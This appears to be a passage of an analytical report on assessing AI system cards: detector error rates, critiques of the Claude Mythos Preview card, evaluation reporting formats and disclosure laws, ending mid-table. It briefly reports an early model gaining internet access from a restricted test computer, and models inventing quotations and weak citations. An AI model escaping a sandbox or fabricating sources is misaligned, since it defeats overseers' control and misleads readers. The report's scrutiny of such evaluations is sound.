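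A wrong accusation can also harm a writer. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and readers mocked the magazine Granta for investigating by asking Claude. The accusation came to nothing. Claude may have been better at recognising AI writing than those readers thought, but its answer alone would have been a poor basis for punishing a writer.

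### Applying this to a system card

The longer a card is, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag some of it. Suppose people wrote all of a 300-page card, and a critic checks it page by page with the detector in the example. On average, the detector will flag three pages as machine-written, and the chance of at least one flag is 95%. If the critic publishes only the flagged pages, they will look like proof. At a false positive rate of 0.03%, Pangram's upper limit, the chance of any flag would be about 9%. Pages from the same template may also be flagged or cleared together, so ten flags on similar tables are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

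Checking the whole document at once has the opposite problem. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a test of Pangram 4.1 on a published article that openly attributes many of its passages to ChatGPT. Pangram rated the document 93% human and classed some of the ChatGPT passages as human with high confidence. In another trial, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. These are single cases and don't give an error rate. But a system card also mixes different kinds of text, including old boilerplate, new analysis, tables, and quotations from models. A card that quotes a chatbot at length contains machine-written text even if the company's staff wrote the rest.

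A clean result from a detector is weaker evidence than a flag. In Epoch AI's test, detectors missed at least a quarter of the scientific passages that the model wrote after seeing five samples of the author's work. Epoch AI treated supplying samples as evasion, but it would also be ordinary to draft a new section by showing a model last year's card and asking for the same style. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model drafted a section, and the detector misses 25% of such text and never flags human text, a clean result lowers that chance only to 20%.

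The starting estimate should probably be higher than one in a hundred. Pangram flagged 770 of 1,559 peer reviews that 47 journals published in the autumn of 2026. If its false-positive rate on them was near zero, about half contained substantial machine prose. The reviewers were scientists doing careful technical work, and staff at AI companies probably don't use models much less than they do. But this general expectation isn't evidence about a particular paragraph, and a review shouldn't present it as such.

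The best evidence of whether a machine wrote a text is a statement by its publisher. Anthropic labelled Claude's review in its August 2026 risk report as Claude's work, so readers don't need a detector to identify the author. Companies could similarly state which chapters of a card a model drafted, which it only edited, and who approved the final wording. Drafting histories would also be good evidence, though outsiders rarely see them. Without either, a critic can fairly write that a passage resembles machine prose and name the features that do, but should not state as fact that a machine wrote it.

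### Machine use, checking and support

Signs of machine writing are mainly evidence of whether someone used a machine. They are weaker evidence of whether a person checked the text or whether its claims are supported. Suppose a report states, "The model solved 425 of 500 tasks." A language model may have drafted that sentence from the test log, and an engineer may then have compared it with the log and found it correct. Or an engineer may have typed it from memory, without any help or checking, when the log showed 452. A reader who relied on a perfect detector would distrust the sentence only in the first case, where it is correct.

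To find out whether someone checked the text, a reader can look for named reviewers, a corrections log, and agreement between the text and the tables. Smooth prose is not evidence of checking, since a model can produce it in seconds.

Whether a claim is supported depends on the test behind it, not on who or what wrote the sentence. When nobody can check a passage, a reader may still ask whether to trust it less if a machine wrote it.

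Some signs of machine writing also point to a problem with the claim itself. A sentence that calls an evaluation "robust" but gives no number is missing a result, and one that mentions "the retry-gated eval path" without explaining it is missing a definition. A reader can ask the company for the result or the definition without knowing who wrote the sentence. That request is harder to dismiss than an accusation of machine writing, because the company can't answer it by saying a human wrote the text.

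## Outside accounts of the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most people who wanted to judge that decision couldn't try the model, so they relied on its system card or on other people's accounts of it. Those accounts differ on how dangerous the model was, and one attributes the card to the wrong company.

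### A story in the card

On April 8, a day after the card came out, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote on X that a story in it "still has the signs of flawed LLM writing". Blockchain.News' *Mythos System Card Writing Quality* (2026) presented this as a remark about how well models write fiction. Smith's *Ethan Mollick Critiques OpenAI's Mythos Story as Flawed LLM Writing*, which covered the comment on gentic.news, is labeled "AI-Generated".

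The gentic.news item attributes the card to OpenAI throughout. It also treats the story as part of the company's explanation of its safety methods and suggests that such prose in a safety document casts doubt on human oversight.

That is a second mistake. The story comes from the card's impressions chapter, where Anthropic printed replies from a Slack bot that ran on Mythos Preview. Two of the replies are short stories, each printed after a user's request and labeled as the model's. Mollick's complaint about back-and-forth banter fits "The Sign Painter", since the other story has no dialogue. Anthropic was displaying the model's fiction, so the story's machine-like style is not evidence of who wrote the rest of the card.

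The blogger Coagulopath (2026) correctly identified "The Sign Painter" as model output, quoted it in full and panned it. Because the review includes the whole story, readers can check its criticisms and disagree. Coagulopath complains that the painter's apprentice does nothing and that the painter has an epiphany on his own. But in the story, the painter's anger leaves him as he watches her repaint a sign, and he tells her so. Coagulopath also asks what the prompt was, a good question because the system card gives only "[request for a short story]".

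### Seven pages out of 244

In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer of flyingpenguin argued that Anthropic had spent only seven of the system card's 244 pages on the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Ottenheimer said those pages lacked details that security specialists expect. They contained no mention of fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input until it crashes) and no CVE numbers (which identify publicly known flaws), CVSS scores (which rate severity), or CWE codes (which classify flaws by type).

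Ottenheimer cites page numbers, so the claims are quick to check.

| Claim in the article | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| The cybersecurity section has seven of 244 pages | Seven is right (pages 47 to 53), but the last appendix is on page 245 |
| The section doesn't mention fuzzers, CVE, CVSS or CWE | Right |
| "Thousands" appears once in the card, about transcripts | It appears twice on page 59, both times about transcripts |
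| The section has no comparison baseline | No existing security tools, but earlier Claude models |
| Anthropic did all the testing in the section | Unnamed outside partners did some of it |

Some of the evidence is outside the seven-page section. On its first page, Anthropic refers readers to a blog post for its results on real software, and the alignment chapter describes an early version of the model gaining internet access from a restricted test computer. But Ottenheimer is right that the section doesn't give the number of newly discovered flaws, although headlines mentioned "thousands" of them.

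### Which omissions matter

In April, Anthropic had a good reason not to list the flaws, since details of unpatched ones help attackers. It has since released some of the missing information. By November 2, according to its disclosure dashboard, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 230 CVE records (Anthropic, 2026). The total includes flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The low share of patched flaws fits Ottenheimer's argument that fixing flaws is a bigger bottleneck than finding them, though maintainers may also have considered many of the reports unimportant.

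The missing comparison with existing tools matters most. Anthropic restricted the model because it might give attackers an ability they lacked, and beating earlier Claude models doesn't show that it would. Someone could test this by running Mythos Preview, a fuzzer and a cheaper model on the same software with the same budget, and counting the serious flaws each finds.

Ottenheimer offers a test by the startup AISLE as the missing comparison. Anthropic had showcased a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight open models that AISLE tried detected it. But AISLE had pointed them at the flaw after Anthropic announced it. On the CyberGym benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Ottenheimer rejects that result as an "open-book exam" because the model is given a description of a known flaw. By that standard, AISLE's test doesn't show that cheap models could have found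 the FreeBSD flaw unaided.

Readers also need the false-alarm rate, because thousands of mostly wrong reports would waste maintainers' time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relies on just 198 manual reviews. A sample that size can be large enough. If reviewers had confirmed 90% of a random sample of 198, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 94%. How Anthropic chose the 198 matters more than how many it reviewed.

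By contrast, the missing acronyms hardly matter. A table of flaws by severity would have been just as useful without the term CVSS.

### One Firefox test, several accounts

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each of 50 categories of crashes in Firefox 147. The model had to turn a crash into an exploit that could run an attacker's code. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage such code can do, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%). Almost all of these successes relied on the same two bugs, and when Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

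*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, says that Mythos Preview turned vulnerabilities "it found" in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. But Opus 4.6 had found the crashes, and most of the 181 successes used the same two bugs.

Ottenheimer gets both points right but goes too far in treating the drop to 4.4% as the collapse of the finding. The model reliably exploits the best bugs available (72.4%) but has much more trouble with the others (4.4%). An attacker may need only one exploit. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, 50 attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time. Real attempts probably fail for shared reasons, which would lower that figure. Ottenheimer's discussion of the test also omits Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could use four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

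Some outside accounts overstate the wider danger, and others understate it. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* describes an AI that "can break into almost any computer on Earth". The outside partners' results in the card are much more limited. Mythos Preview could attack at least small company networks with weak security, but it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

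Ottenheimer concludes from these failures that the model "cannot compromise a properly patched, properly configured target". Two failed tests can't establish that, especially since the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The UK's AI Security Institute was more careful. Replying to a reader who cited its evaluation in a comment on the article, Ottenheimer quotes the institute as unable to say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

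### Mowshowitz's reading

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, goes through much of the same card section by section, quoting long passages and responding to them. The post skips the cybersecurity section because Mowshowitz thinks it is the wrong place to learn what the model can do. Mowshowitz admits to "taking Anthropic's word" on the model's hacking abilities because Anthropic has identified many bugs, large technology and security companies are cooperating, and a false claim would quickly backfire. These reasons support the general claim about the model's abilities better than they support any particular number.

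Mowshowitz usually makes clear which statements are inferences. In a trial of virology protocols, people who used Mythos Preview made about four critical errors on average, and Mowshowitz estimates that about 2% of attempts would have none. The estimate is correct if errors occur independently at a constant average rate, since e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. Mowshowitz adds that attempts might never succeed if some errors always occur.

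The post also records a change of mind and the reasons for it. Anthropic had disclosed that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that rewards the model mistakenly had access to its written reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Mowshowitz first called the mistake "basically fatal" but, after hearing objections, wrote, "On reflection I overreacted."

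Mowshowitz appears to make at least one slip. He credits METR and Epoch AI with a test in which the model rediscovered ideas from unpublished research, but the card seems to attribute the test to other outside partners.

### Reasons to rely on a commentator

Readers should first look for good evidence that the commentator has read the source, such as page numbers or a list of skipped sections like Mowshowitz's. Figures and quotations should also be easy to trace. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) names the table behind its chart of Mythos Preview's scores, and states that Anthropic reported all the figures and that nobody had independently verified them.

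Commentators need expertise in the specific question they are judging. Ottenheimer knows a lot about exploits but makes a statistical mistake about Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each challenge and the other models 30 times, and Ottenheimer thinks this difference favours Mythos Preview. Fewer runs make an average less precise but don't tend to raise it.

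A skilled writer can also catch a model's mistakes. Betteridge's essay *The worst of us*, which compares the card with a Harlan Ellison story, includes an Ellison quotation that Claude supplied. Betteridge knew Ellison's writing well enough to recognise that the quotation was invented, and explained this at the end. Someone who knew Ellison less well might have published it as real.

A commentator should also separate facts from inferences. Ottenheimer's page references support the figures from the Firefox test, but not the charge that Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model, is "regulatory capture". Supporting that charge would take evidence about the companies' influence on regulators.

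Corrections and updates matter too, because even a correct statement can go out of date. In April, Ottenheimer wrote that no Glasswing partner had confirmed a specific finding. On May 13, Palo Alto Networks attributed an unusually large batch of 26 CVEs to scanning its own code with Mythos. flyingpenguin then disputed that account using the company's published list of advisories. This is a useful response because other people can check the list. Anyone who quotes the April article should give its date.

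Readers don't need to know much about the commentator when they can check a claim themselves, so these signs matter more for claims they can't check or don't have time to check.

### Early access and payment

Some commentators get to use a model before its release, which lets them publish on launch day an account based on their own testing. Early access also gives the company some influence, since it can choose testers who are likely to be friendly and leave critics out next time.

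In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, Willison (2026) disclosed "a few days of preview access" to Meta's model. Willison attributed the claimed improvements to Meta, linked to the company's evaluation report, and showed the result of a personal test, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. The post includes the commands for repeating the test but doesn't mention payment or the terms of the access.

Artificial Analysis had a closer role, disclosing in *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) that it had "supported Meta with pre-release evaluation". Meta may have paid for the tests, or only provided the model early.

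Some of the published results are unflattering. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.1 an index score of 51, against 60 for Claude Fable 5. It also explained that the model's large gain on a test of factual knowledge came from declining to answer more often, while its accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. The subheading is more favorable, describing the model as token-efficient "compared to its peers". The model used fewer tokens than the three models it tied with, but more than several that scored higher, including Fable 5.

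Readers have little reason to distrust Willison or Artificial Analysis, and their silence about terms isn't evidence of payment. Muse Spark 1.1 was also available through a public API at launch, so sceptics could run their own tests. Early access is a bigger concern for a restricted model like Mythos Preview. In either case, a commentator could explain in two sentences who paid, whether the company saw the results before publication, and whether it could block them.

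### The dispute over machine-written commentary

The forum LessWrong requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised into marked blocks, but exempts light editing. A moderator explained that the rule is meant to keep posts as testimony, so when an author writes "I was surprised by X", readers should be able to assume that a person was surprised. If a model made up that sentence, editing the words around it usually won't make it true.

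In February 2026 LessWrong automatically rejected an analysis of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card under its rule against heavily AI-assisted work. The author had disclosed that four AI models helped draft and check it. Some of its points were good, such as the objection that Anthropic's judgement about automated research now rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, apparently the one METR later criticised.

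But at the start of the analysis, the author also said they had read the full card. Readers can't be sure of that when models helped draft the text, and it mattered here because much of the analysis was about what Anthropic had failed to propose or investigate. A reader can quickly check that a sentence is in a long document, but has to read all of it, or trust someone who has, to confirm that an idea is missing.

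LessWrong's moderators also doubt that authors can judge whether they stand behind what a model wrote for them. One contributor dictated most of a long series, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and reported that the result was no worse than usual. On rereading, they found the text "basically useless" and rewrote almost every sentence. They blamed the lack of detail mostly on the dictation. Another contributor who worked similarly wrote several popular posts, which the moderators accepted without labels.

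*Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive* (Grunewald, 2026) makes three arguments. First, people discover the holes in their reasoning by putting it into sentences, so a writer who delegates the sentences may never find them. Second, AI prose is vague and wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Third, publishing it without a label misleads readers, who expect the author's own considered thoughts.

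To illustrate the vagueness, Grunewald asked Claude Fable 5 for a paragraph on AI chip smuggling, a subject Grunewald had researched, and found fault with eight passages. For instance, the model wrote that chips are easy to smuggle because they are compact. According to Grunewald, smugglers usually move whole servers, which are not compact, and ship them openly under a false description. The model also described a government agency's budget as "better suited to a far smaller problem" instead of giving the figure.

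This shows that a non-expert can miss many errors in a fluent paragraph, but not that people make fewer errors, because Grunewald didn't examine a human-written paragraph in the same way and knew that a model had written this one. Grunewald also suspects that one misleading estimate in the paragraph came from Grunewald's own 2023 report, which was probably wrong by a factor of ten. A better test would have experts mark errors in paragraphs by people and models without knowing which were which.

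*Don't let LLMs write for you* adds that a model can give careless work the usual signs of careful work. If asked for citations where no good ones exist, Claude will link to weak sources as if they were authoritative. If asked to find holes in a muddled argument, it will make up objections for the author to hedge against. A reader should therefore open a citation or two before giving the author credit for them.

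However, a sound argument is sound no matter who or what wrote it. Anyone with the Opus 4.6 card could check the rejected analysis's point about the survey, so it would be a mistake to dismiss that point only because a model helped write it.

Forum moderators still have to decide how to spend their time. Suppose each machine-drafted analysis takes an hour to check and one in 20 contains something both new and correct. Moderators would then spend 20 hours for each useful post, so it may be sensible to refuse all such analyses, even though they would lose some good ones. That is a reason not to publish an analysis, but it doesn't show that the claims in it are false.

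Labelling machine-written text helps readers judge testimony, because they then know not to take "I was surprised" at face value. Grunewald accepts short machine-written passages if the author labels them. But a label doesn't show that anyone has checked the facts. gentic.news labelled its item correctly and still named the wrong company, although Anthropic's web address is on the card's cover.

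## Evaluation Cards and other proposed reporting formats

Researchers have proposed standard formats for evaluation reports, so that readers would find the harness, the grader and the number of attempts in the same place in each one. The most ambitious is Evaluation Cards, a public database launched in June 2026 that shows each score alongside what is known about the test behind it and flags what is missing. All these formats are voluntary, though the law may separately require some disclosures.

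### How an Evaluation Card is built

To decide what a card should contain, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*EVALUATION CARDS*, 2026) reviewed papers that recommend how to evaluate AI systems or report the results. They found 748 candidates, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 test results, while the body gives 12 and 101,955, but these discrepancies don't affect the findings. One of the colleagues, Michael Riegler, led Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 card.

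A card combines three kinds of data. Benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to summarise papers and dataset pages. Scores and test settings come from Every Eval Ever, a repository that volunteers maintain. Model details, such as release date and size, come from public catalogues.

Software then has to match names that refer to the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It was right for 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks, in samples of 200 names each. A wrong match can make two different tests look like one test with conflicting results.

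Each score also gets a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, someone might write that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. The path shows that this was its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as listed by Artificial Analysis.

### How the four signals work

The software's reproducibility check flags a result if the record lacks the temperature or the maximum output length. For agentic tests, it also checks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. An unflagged result may still be impossible to rerun, because the check doesn't require the reasoning effort or the number of attempts.

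**Completeness.** Each benchmark gets the average of 28 fields:

completeness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Here s is 1 for a filled field and 0 for an empty one. A field with several parts gets a fraction, so two parts out of four count as 0.5.

**Provenance and risk.** An Evaluation Card shows whether the developer, an outsider or both together ran the test, and whether anyone else has reported a score for the same model and metric. It also lists risks that IBM's risk atlas associates with the benchmark. There is no numerical score.

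**Comparability.** The software flags a group of scores for the same model and metric if

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05

It does this once for different settings and once for different reporters. On a scale from 0 to 100, the limit is five points, regardless of how many questions the test has. If two runs on a 25-problem test differ by two problems, they are eight points apart and get a flag, though chance could easily explain the gap. A four-point gap on a test with 10,000 questions gets no flag, though it is almost certainly not due to chance.

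### What the database shows

The database covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In the table, a "result" is one model's score on one metric of one benchmark.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one setting needed for a rerun | 96.5% |
| Results without the maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Results without the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agentic results without an evaluation plan or limits | 100% |
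| Basic settings on record for developers' own results | 0.0% |
| Basic settings on record for outsiders' results on the same models and benchmarks | 16.6% |
| Completeness of the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with only one reporter | 98.2% |
| Results from several organizations that differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% |

The gap between 0.0% and 16.6% concerns missing settings, not scores, across 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported. The database is incomplete. If a company publishes its temperature setting in a system card and nobody copies it into the repository, the setting counts as missing. The figure therefore shows that these details rarely reach a place where readers can compare them, though developers may still publish them elsewhere.

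The 10.7% median is even easier to misread. It equals three of 28 fields, and the database had descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has scores, those with a description averaged 93% and the rest 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects how many descriptions the tool had produced so far. If the tool produced similar descriptions for the other 424, the median could rise to around 93% without any new documentation from the benchmarks' makers.

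The 51.9% figure (94 of 181 cases) compares organizations of any kind, so it isn't evidence that developers inflate their scores. Some of the disagreements may also not be real. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% in results from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 61.8% in results from the research group Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two organizations may have tested different ones. The model QwQ-32B scored 76.4% in results from Artificial Analysis and 12.0% on an old Hugging Face leaderboard. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 12% is close to guessing, and testing software that failed to read the model's answers is a more likely explanation than a real disagreement about its ability.

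The finding that 98.2% of pairs have only one reporter is more useful, even allowing for gaps in the repository, because it means that nearly all scores in the database have no second measurement to compare them with. Results reported only by the developer were most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), where scores also depend most on the harness, and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

### Four other formats

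| Format | What it covers | Who fills it in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards (2026) | Scores, with data on the benchmark, run and model | Software, from public databases | Flags and a completeness figure |
| EvalCards (2025) | One model's languages, abilities, safety tests and outside risk assessments | The developer | A short card |
| AI Transparency Atlas (2025) | Public documents about one model, mainly on safety | Three language models, by majority vote | A weighted percentage |
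| Stanford's transparency index (December 2025) | 100 items about a company, from training data to customers | The company, or Stanford's team if it declines | A score out of 100 |
| STREAM (2025) | Chemical and biological tests in a company's report | The developer as a template, outsiders as a checklist | Met, partly met or not met, for each criterion |

EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate projects, despite their similar names. Dhar and colleagues kept the EvalCards form short so that it would be easy to write. Their example for OLMo-2, a small open model, has nine ability scores, each with a metric and a note on prompting. Because the form is so short, it has no separate fields for the harness, reasoning effort or uncertainty, which would have to go in a footnote. EvalCards would also have developers link to a form for challenging a claim, name the team that answers and publish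 a timetable for replies, and the other formats would do well to copy this.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) and Stanford's index both score transparency, but their results can differ widely. The Atlas puts xAI among the leaders with about 80%, while Stanford's index has it tied for last with 14 points out of 100. They may have looked at different models, but their criteria also differ. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks for documents on safety and critical risks and none for benchmark scores on ability. Stanford's index gives 34 points for training data, computing power and other inputs, and xAI got at most three of them. Neither total shows whether a reader can check an xAI coding score.

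The individual items in Stanford's transparency index are more informative than the total scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities. Only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

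In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the companies' average score fell to 41, from 58 in 2024. This is weak evidence that they became more secretive, because the team had rewritten the test and only nine of the 100 items stayed the same. A better sign is that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower subject than the other formats, in more detail. Its 28 criteria include several that the others lack. For instance, a company should state which result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether its staff disagreed about the interpretation. The criteria measure how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is.

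Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding alternatives that can't both apply, STREAM had 23 criteria. At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, and no report met any of the other seven, even in part. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a description of what result would overturn its conclusion.

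OpenAI's report on o3 shows why such details matter. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59%. The test's makers recommend a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress on a dangerous subject, because the easier version couldn't show it.

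### A sample record

The record below is for the invented coding score of 85.0%, or 425 of 500 tasks. "New" marks fields that aren't in the five formats' published checklists.

| Field | Entry | Source of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model X 2.1, the version on sale since November 3, 2026 | Evaluation Cards, STREAM |
| Test date | November 9 to 11, 2026 | Evaluation Cards |
| Task list | All 500 tasks in version 1.2 of the benchmark; list of task numbers attached | Evaluation Cards |
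| Harness | Public harness, version 4.0; command line and file editor; 60 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task | Evaluation Cards |
| Reasoning effort | Default ("medium") | Evaluation Cards |
| Attempts | One per task; no other full runs of this version | STREAM for the number of runs; unreported runs are new |
| Grader | The benchmark's own automatic tests, unchanged | STREAM |
| Exclusions | None. Ten refusals count as failures; without them the score is 86.7% | New |
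| Uncertainty | Standard error 1.6 points; 95% interval 81.9% to 88.1% | STREAM, Evaluation Cards |
| What would contradict the score | A rerun with the same tasks and settings that scores below 80.6% | STREAM |
| Cost | $1,150 at list prices, or $2.30 per task | New |
| Released outputs | The model's code changes and the test logs for all 500 tasks | Evaluation Cards |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer ran the test and owns 10% of the company that makes the benchmark | Evaluation Cards for who ran the test; ownership is new |
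| Machine drafting | A language model drafted the harness entry from the settings file. Helen Marsh, head of evaluation, checked it against the logs and answers for the whole record | New |

The limit of 80.6% allows for random variation in both runs. If each run's score has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, the standard error of their difference is at most 2.3 points, and about 95% of honest reruns should score within 4.4 points of the original. The developer would need to explain a score below the limit, though it wouldn't prove dishonesty.

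The transparency index is a good model for the conflicts field. Wan and colleagues disclosed that Klyman joined Google, one of the companies they scored, in October 2025. They said that Klyman then stopped working on the index and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### Objections to standard forms

Companies can fill in a form without being candid. Suppose a company runs a test five times and publishes the best run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, this raises the published score by about 1.2 points on average, yet a record describing only that run would contain no false statement. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a plan written before the test, which would help, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The sample record instead requires the company to state whether there were other full runs. The company could still lie,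 but a named person would be responsible for that specific statement, and a colleague who knew about the other runs could contradict it.

A company may also openly refuse to answer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists the information on public training datasets as proprietary and scores it zero. That score is right for an index of what the public knows, but the refusal is still useful to readers because "withheld" and "not measured" call for different follow-up questions. A record should allow both as entries.

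Another objection is that scoring rewards filling in more fields. MMLU-Pro has entries for 26 of the 28 fields in Evaluation Cards, yet 98% of its results lack a setting needed for a rerun. Companies could likewise fill in the easy fields and advertise the total. Reuel and colleagues call this risk "safetywashing" and assign no grades or pass marks for that reason. I doubt that is enough, because people can still rank benchmarks by their completeness figures.

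Stanford's team dealt with the problem by making its scoring criteria stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point for describing its model's ability as "text generation", but now it has to list the specific abilities it trained the model for. Another solution is to drop the total score and require a short list of fields. A company that left out the grader would then fail, however much else it reported.

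Full release can spoil a test, and the Fable 5 card showed other good reasons to keep some material private, but a company can usually still disclose something. For the private 33-question test on biological weapons in Claude Opus 4's report, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example, with dangerous details removed if necessary. Where even that is too risky, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent body and printing its statement in the report.

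Evaluation Cards also has a field for a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. A company could publish the checksum of its results file at launch and show the file to an auditor a year later. The auditor could confirm that the file was the same, but not that the company had recorded the results honestly.

Finally, small developers may struggle with the work and expense of reporting. Stanford gave companies four to six weeks to answer its 100 items, and one company declined because its team was too busy. The sample record takes much less work to fill in, because anyone who runs the test has to choose the harness, effort and grader anyway, and a developer can calculate the standard error without a second run. Outside checking is the main expense, but a small developer could leave it out as long as it notes the omission in the record. Dhar and colleagues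 similarly want forms that don't require costly extra tests.

Small size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google or Meta, came second and third in Stanford's index with 72 and 66 points. But they sell mainly to businesses, which have more use for such information than consumers do, so a small developer without business customers might find the work harder to justify.

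Software can do some of this work. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. But Stanford's team tried an AI agent on six companies and found that it needed supervision. For the average company, the agent found more than the human researchers on 13 items and less on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, which experts had to filter out. A small developer could let a model fill in the record from its logs, but someone who knows the test would still have to check the entries before signing.

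## What the law requires companies to disclose

A company that ignores every voluntary reporting format still has to publish some information by law. California and the European Union already have disclosure rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The rules deal mainly with catastrophic risk, and those in California, the European Union and New York don't require a company to show readers how it obtained an ordinary benchmark score.

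| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 |
| EU labelling of AI-generated text, Article 50(4) | In force since August 2, 2026 |

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A bill was before Congress in mid-November, and the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws.

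### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day it deploys the model. The report must give the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its published safety framework. A developer can meet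 these requirements with a system card that contains all this information.

A company could probably fit these items on two or three pages. They include a benchmark score only if it is among the results of a risk assessment, and even then publishing a summary is enough.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

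Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that only the developer's own staff use therefore doesn't need a public report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It also describes in its framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report.

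Companies may redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR's complaint about Anthropic's redactions shows how much information readers can lose even when a company gives its reasons. These rules cover only documents that the law requires, so a company that leaves the harness out of a launch post doesn't have to explain the omission.

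SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also cannot make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief alone is not enough.

OpenAI's faulty coding chart for GPT-5 would fall outside this rule even if the company had made the error on purpose, because the chart did not concern catastrophic risk. Anthropic's August statement that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" comes closer to falling under the rule, because Anthropic uses that factor in deciding how to manage catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide whether the statement was materially misleading and, if so, whether the good-faith exception covered it.

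### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. On March 27, 2026, she signed the amended version, which copies much of SB 53. The comparison below draws on a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | RAISE as first signed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
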